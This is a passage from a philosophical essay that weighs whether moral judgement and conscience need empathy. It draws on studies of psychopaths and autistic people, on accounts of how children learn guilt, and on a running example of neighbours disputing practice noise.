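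### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

If moral judgement requires empathy, people who lack empathy should judge badly. Psychologists have therefore studied psychopaths, who tend to be callous, feel little fear, and show no guilt or remorse when they hurt people.

A common test checks whether people treat moral rules differently from conventional ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found that most children do so by their fourth birthday. They say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten imprisoned psychopaths and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other prisoners answered much as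 most adults do, but the psychopaths treated both kinds of rule alike. Blair thought this was because psychopaths lack empathy, so a victim's suffering doesn't give them a special reason to condemn hitting.

Prinz instead attributes the result to psychopaths' generally shallow emotions. A child who feels little fear won't learn much from punishment, and a child who feels little sadness won't be very upset when a parent withdraws affection. Such children would miss many moral lessons even if none required sharing a victim's pain.

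Blair's result was also odd. As Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013), the psychopaths tended to say that breaking *any* rule would be wrong, even if the authorities allowed it, rather than dismissing hitting as a mere breach of school rules. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed to get out of prison early.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they picked out those acts. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

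Levy thinks this conclusion was hasty. The hint about the number of acts made the task easier, and the experimenters asked what most people would think, not what the offenders thought. An anthropologist can report which acts a village condemns without personally condemning them. Levy adds that higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did predict worse performance. Still, a 2013 survey of research using this test and five other tools, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that psychopaths' deficits in moral judgement are subtle, if they have any.

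Research on psychopaths now gives little support to the claim that people need empathy to recognise what is wrong. Many psychopaths can identify the acts that other people condemn, yet psychopaths often behave terribly. This fits better with the claim that people need some kind of feeling to care about what is wrong. But psychopaths lack guilt and fear as well as empathy, so studying them can't easily show which missing feeling matters most.

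### Autism and conscience

Many people have believed that autistic people lack empathy too. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) points out that it isn't at all clear that they share the psychopath's indifference to morality. She argues that the moral thinking of autistic people without intellectual disabilities supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. On a Kantian account, people act morally because they care about doing what they have reason to do. A woman who struggles to guess her neighbours' feelings can still ask which considerations ought to count for everyone. She may then act more conscientiously than a neighbour who reads people easily.

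How far this counts against empathy depends on what autistic people find difficult. *Multifaceted empathy differences in children and adults with autism* (2021) calls it a long-standing error to presume that autistic people lack the ability or desire to relate to others. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026), researchers consistently find that autistic people have more difficulty working out what others think and feel. But findings about emotional responses conflict, with some studies reporting weaker responses and others equal or stronger ones. They may conflict partly because some researchers measure concern for the other person, some measure personal distress, and some combine the two.

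Some recent evidence is less encouraging. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* (2024) reports that autistic participants scored lower on average for both understanding and sharing feelings, even when they read descriptions of situations and didn't have to interpret faces or voices. Some of the difference may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, rather than from autism itself, according to *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*. The design of the tests may also explain part of it. Komeda, Kosaka and colleagues (2019), in *Do Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorders Help Other People*, note that researchers designed most of their materials for people without autism, and that adults with and without autism respond empathetically to people like themselves.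 A lower average score on a test of shared feeling doesn't mean that autistic people don't care about others.

This makes Kennett's argument harder to assess. If autistic people often feel concern for others, their consciences may depend partly on that concern. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith suggested something similar, as Passos-Ferreira explains in *In defense of empathy* (2015). Suppose Ben's autistic neighbour doesn't realise that her trumpet wakes him, and stops as soon as he tells her. She may stop because she is sorry for him, because she recognises a good reason to stop, or both. Her behaviour is good evidence that a person can be considerate without being quick to see things from another's perspective, but it doesn't show whether she could be considerate without any fellow feeling.

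### Could a child learn guilt without empathy?

Prinz thinks children can learn morality from punishment and imitation. A girl who hits her brother may lose a treat and fear losing her parents' love, and she sees how angry they are. She learns to feel bad about hitting and to get angry when other children do it. Prinz says that the victim is often forgotten as soon as the punishment begins. *Not By Empathy Alone* quotes a passage in which he cites one study where children distinguished moral from conventional rules before their third birthday, and another suggesting that empathy does not actively enter into their moral reasoning until high school. However, a child could respond to a friend's tears for years before mentioning them as a reason.

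Passos-Ferreira accepts that moral systems could exist without empathy, and claims only that human beings need it to develop a moral sense. She thinks children can pick up simple emotions such as fear and sadness by copying what they see. But guilt, shame and regret also involve beliefs and motives that other people can't directly see. She therefore argues that children must learn to share and imagine other people's feelings before they can develop guilt, shame or regret. She also thinks this could explain psychopathy, since people who feel little fear will share little of their victims' fear.

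This is a plausible account of how guilt differs from fear of punishment. If the girl had learned only to fear her parents' anger, she would be relieved when they didn't find out. To feel guilty, she has to understand that she hurt her brother and mind that she did. But Passos-Ferreira counts imagining someone's perspective as empathy. Prinz, who doesn't, could agree that the girl must understand that her brother is hurt but deny that she must share his pain.

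### More to morality than judgement

Isern-Mas and Gomila object that Prinz reduces morality to making moral judgements, learning to make them and acting on them. They imagine a robot programmed with moral principles. It could judge cases correctly and even act on its judgements, but to the robot the principles would be just another program. They argue that a morally competent person also responds to others spontaneously and feels bound by what others can demand. A boy learns not to hit his sister because she cries when he does, and because he feels indignant when someone hits him.

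They also point out that an imperfect capacity can still be necessary. A peacock's tail makes flying harder because it evolved to attract mates, but the bird still needs it for stability. Similarly, empathy might be bad at producing impartial judgements, but people might still need it when they deal with one another.

This leads them to reconsider partiality. For them, being impartial means not favouring one's own interests, and doesn't require treating a stranger like a friend. That is a reasonable account of what people owe their friends and families. But Ann and Ben's adviser is already impartial in this sense and still doesn't know what to decide.

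Isern-Mas and Gomila say that if empathy means only catching another person's emotion, we would probably all agree that morality can do without it. Prinz leaves open that concern may be highly important to morality, or even necessary. The two sides still disagree about whether a person could feel guilt or indignation without ever taking someone else's perspective. Isern-Mas and Gomila find such a person hard to imagine, which is a weaker reason than evidence from children would be.

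### Hoffman on principles and feeling

Martin Hoffman, whose work on discipline Slote used, gave empathy and principles different roles in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000). As Passos-Ferreira describes his theory, empathy begins at birth as emotional contagion and matures late in the second year, when children can fully distinguish themselves from others. Hoffman thought principles could steady adults' empathy when several people had claims, by keeping one person's distress from crowding out everyone else's. Empathy would in turn motivate people to act on the principles. Someone who has felt for people cheated of their wages will care about fair pay even when not thinking of a particular worker.

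Like Schopenhauer's reservoir of compassion, this helps to explain why people care about a rule when they aren't feeling for anyone, but not which rule they should care about. A man who has felt for exhausted workers may become attached to the principle of rewarding effort, and a nurse who has felt for her patients to the principle of meeting needs. If the two principles conflict, each has feeling behind it. Attachment to a principle doesn't always steady people either, since Batson's supervisors favoured the worker they felt for even though they agreed that this was less fair.

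Prinz doubts that empathy motivates people much. In research he describes in *Not By Empathy Alone*, empathy was only weakly related to helping, and only when helping required little sacrifice. In a study of children, those who looked concerned as they watched someone in need were more likely to help, but those who shared the person's emotion were not. If that finding is typical, Hoffman's theory is more plausible for empathic concern than for shared emotion.

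### What people still need empathy for

Whatever principle the residents adopt, they have to find out how the possible rules would affect each person. Prinz is right that they can often just ask. But Ben may say that he doesn't mind the noise because he is afraid of seeming difficult, and a baby in the next flat can't say anything. Isern-Mas and Gomila think that empathy matters most in dilemmas and other unclear cases, where no established rule gives the answer. Imagining a week of evenings on Ben's side of the wall may lead the adviser to suspect that he is being polite. The adviser should then ask him again, because it is easy to imagine another person's feelings wrongly.

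Understanding how people feel doesn't guarantee fair treatment, as Shawver argued against Kohlberg. Somebody has to care about the neighbours before accurate information will lead to a fair rule. Anger and guilt can make people keep a rule they have accepted, but they give people less reason to look for one before anyone has done wrong. Concern can prompt that search, and so perhaps can the respect for reasons that Kennett emphasises. Prinz objects that we often feel concern only because we already believe that someone has been wronged. But he accepts that we also feel it after natural disasters, when nobody is to blame, so concern doesn't require a prior moral judgement.

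Empathy can also help people notice whom a rule has left out. Suppose the residents forbid music after nine and everyone obeys, so no one feels guilty or angry. Then Ann meets a neighbour on the stairs and sees how exhausted she is. The neighbour works nights and has to sleep in the afternoon, when Ann practises. The residents had overlooked her, much as the man in Okin's argument overlooked what a job's hours meant for mothers. Ann's concern gives them a reason to reconsider the hours. They will then have to weigh the neighbour's sleep against Ben's quiet evenings and Ann's need for some time to practise.
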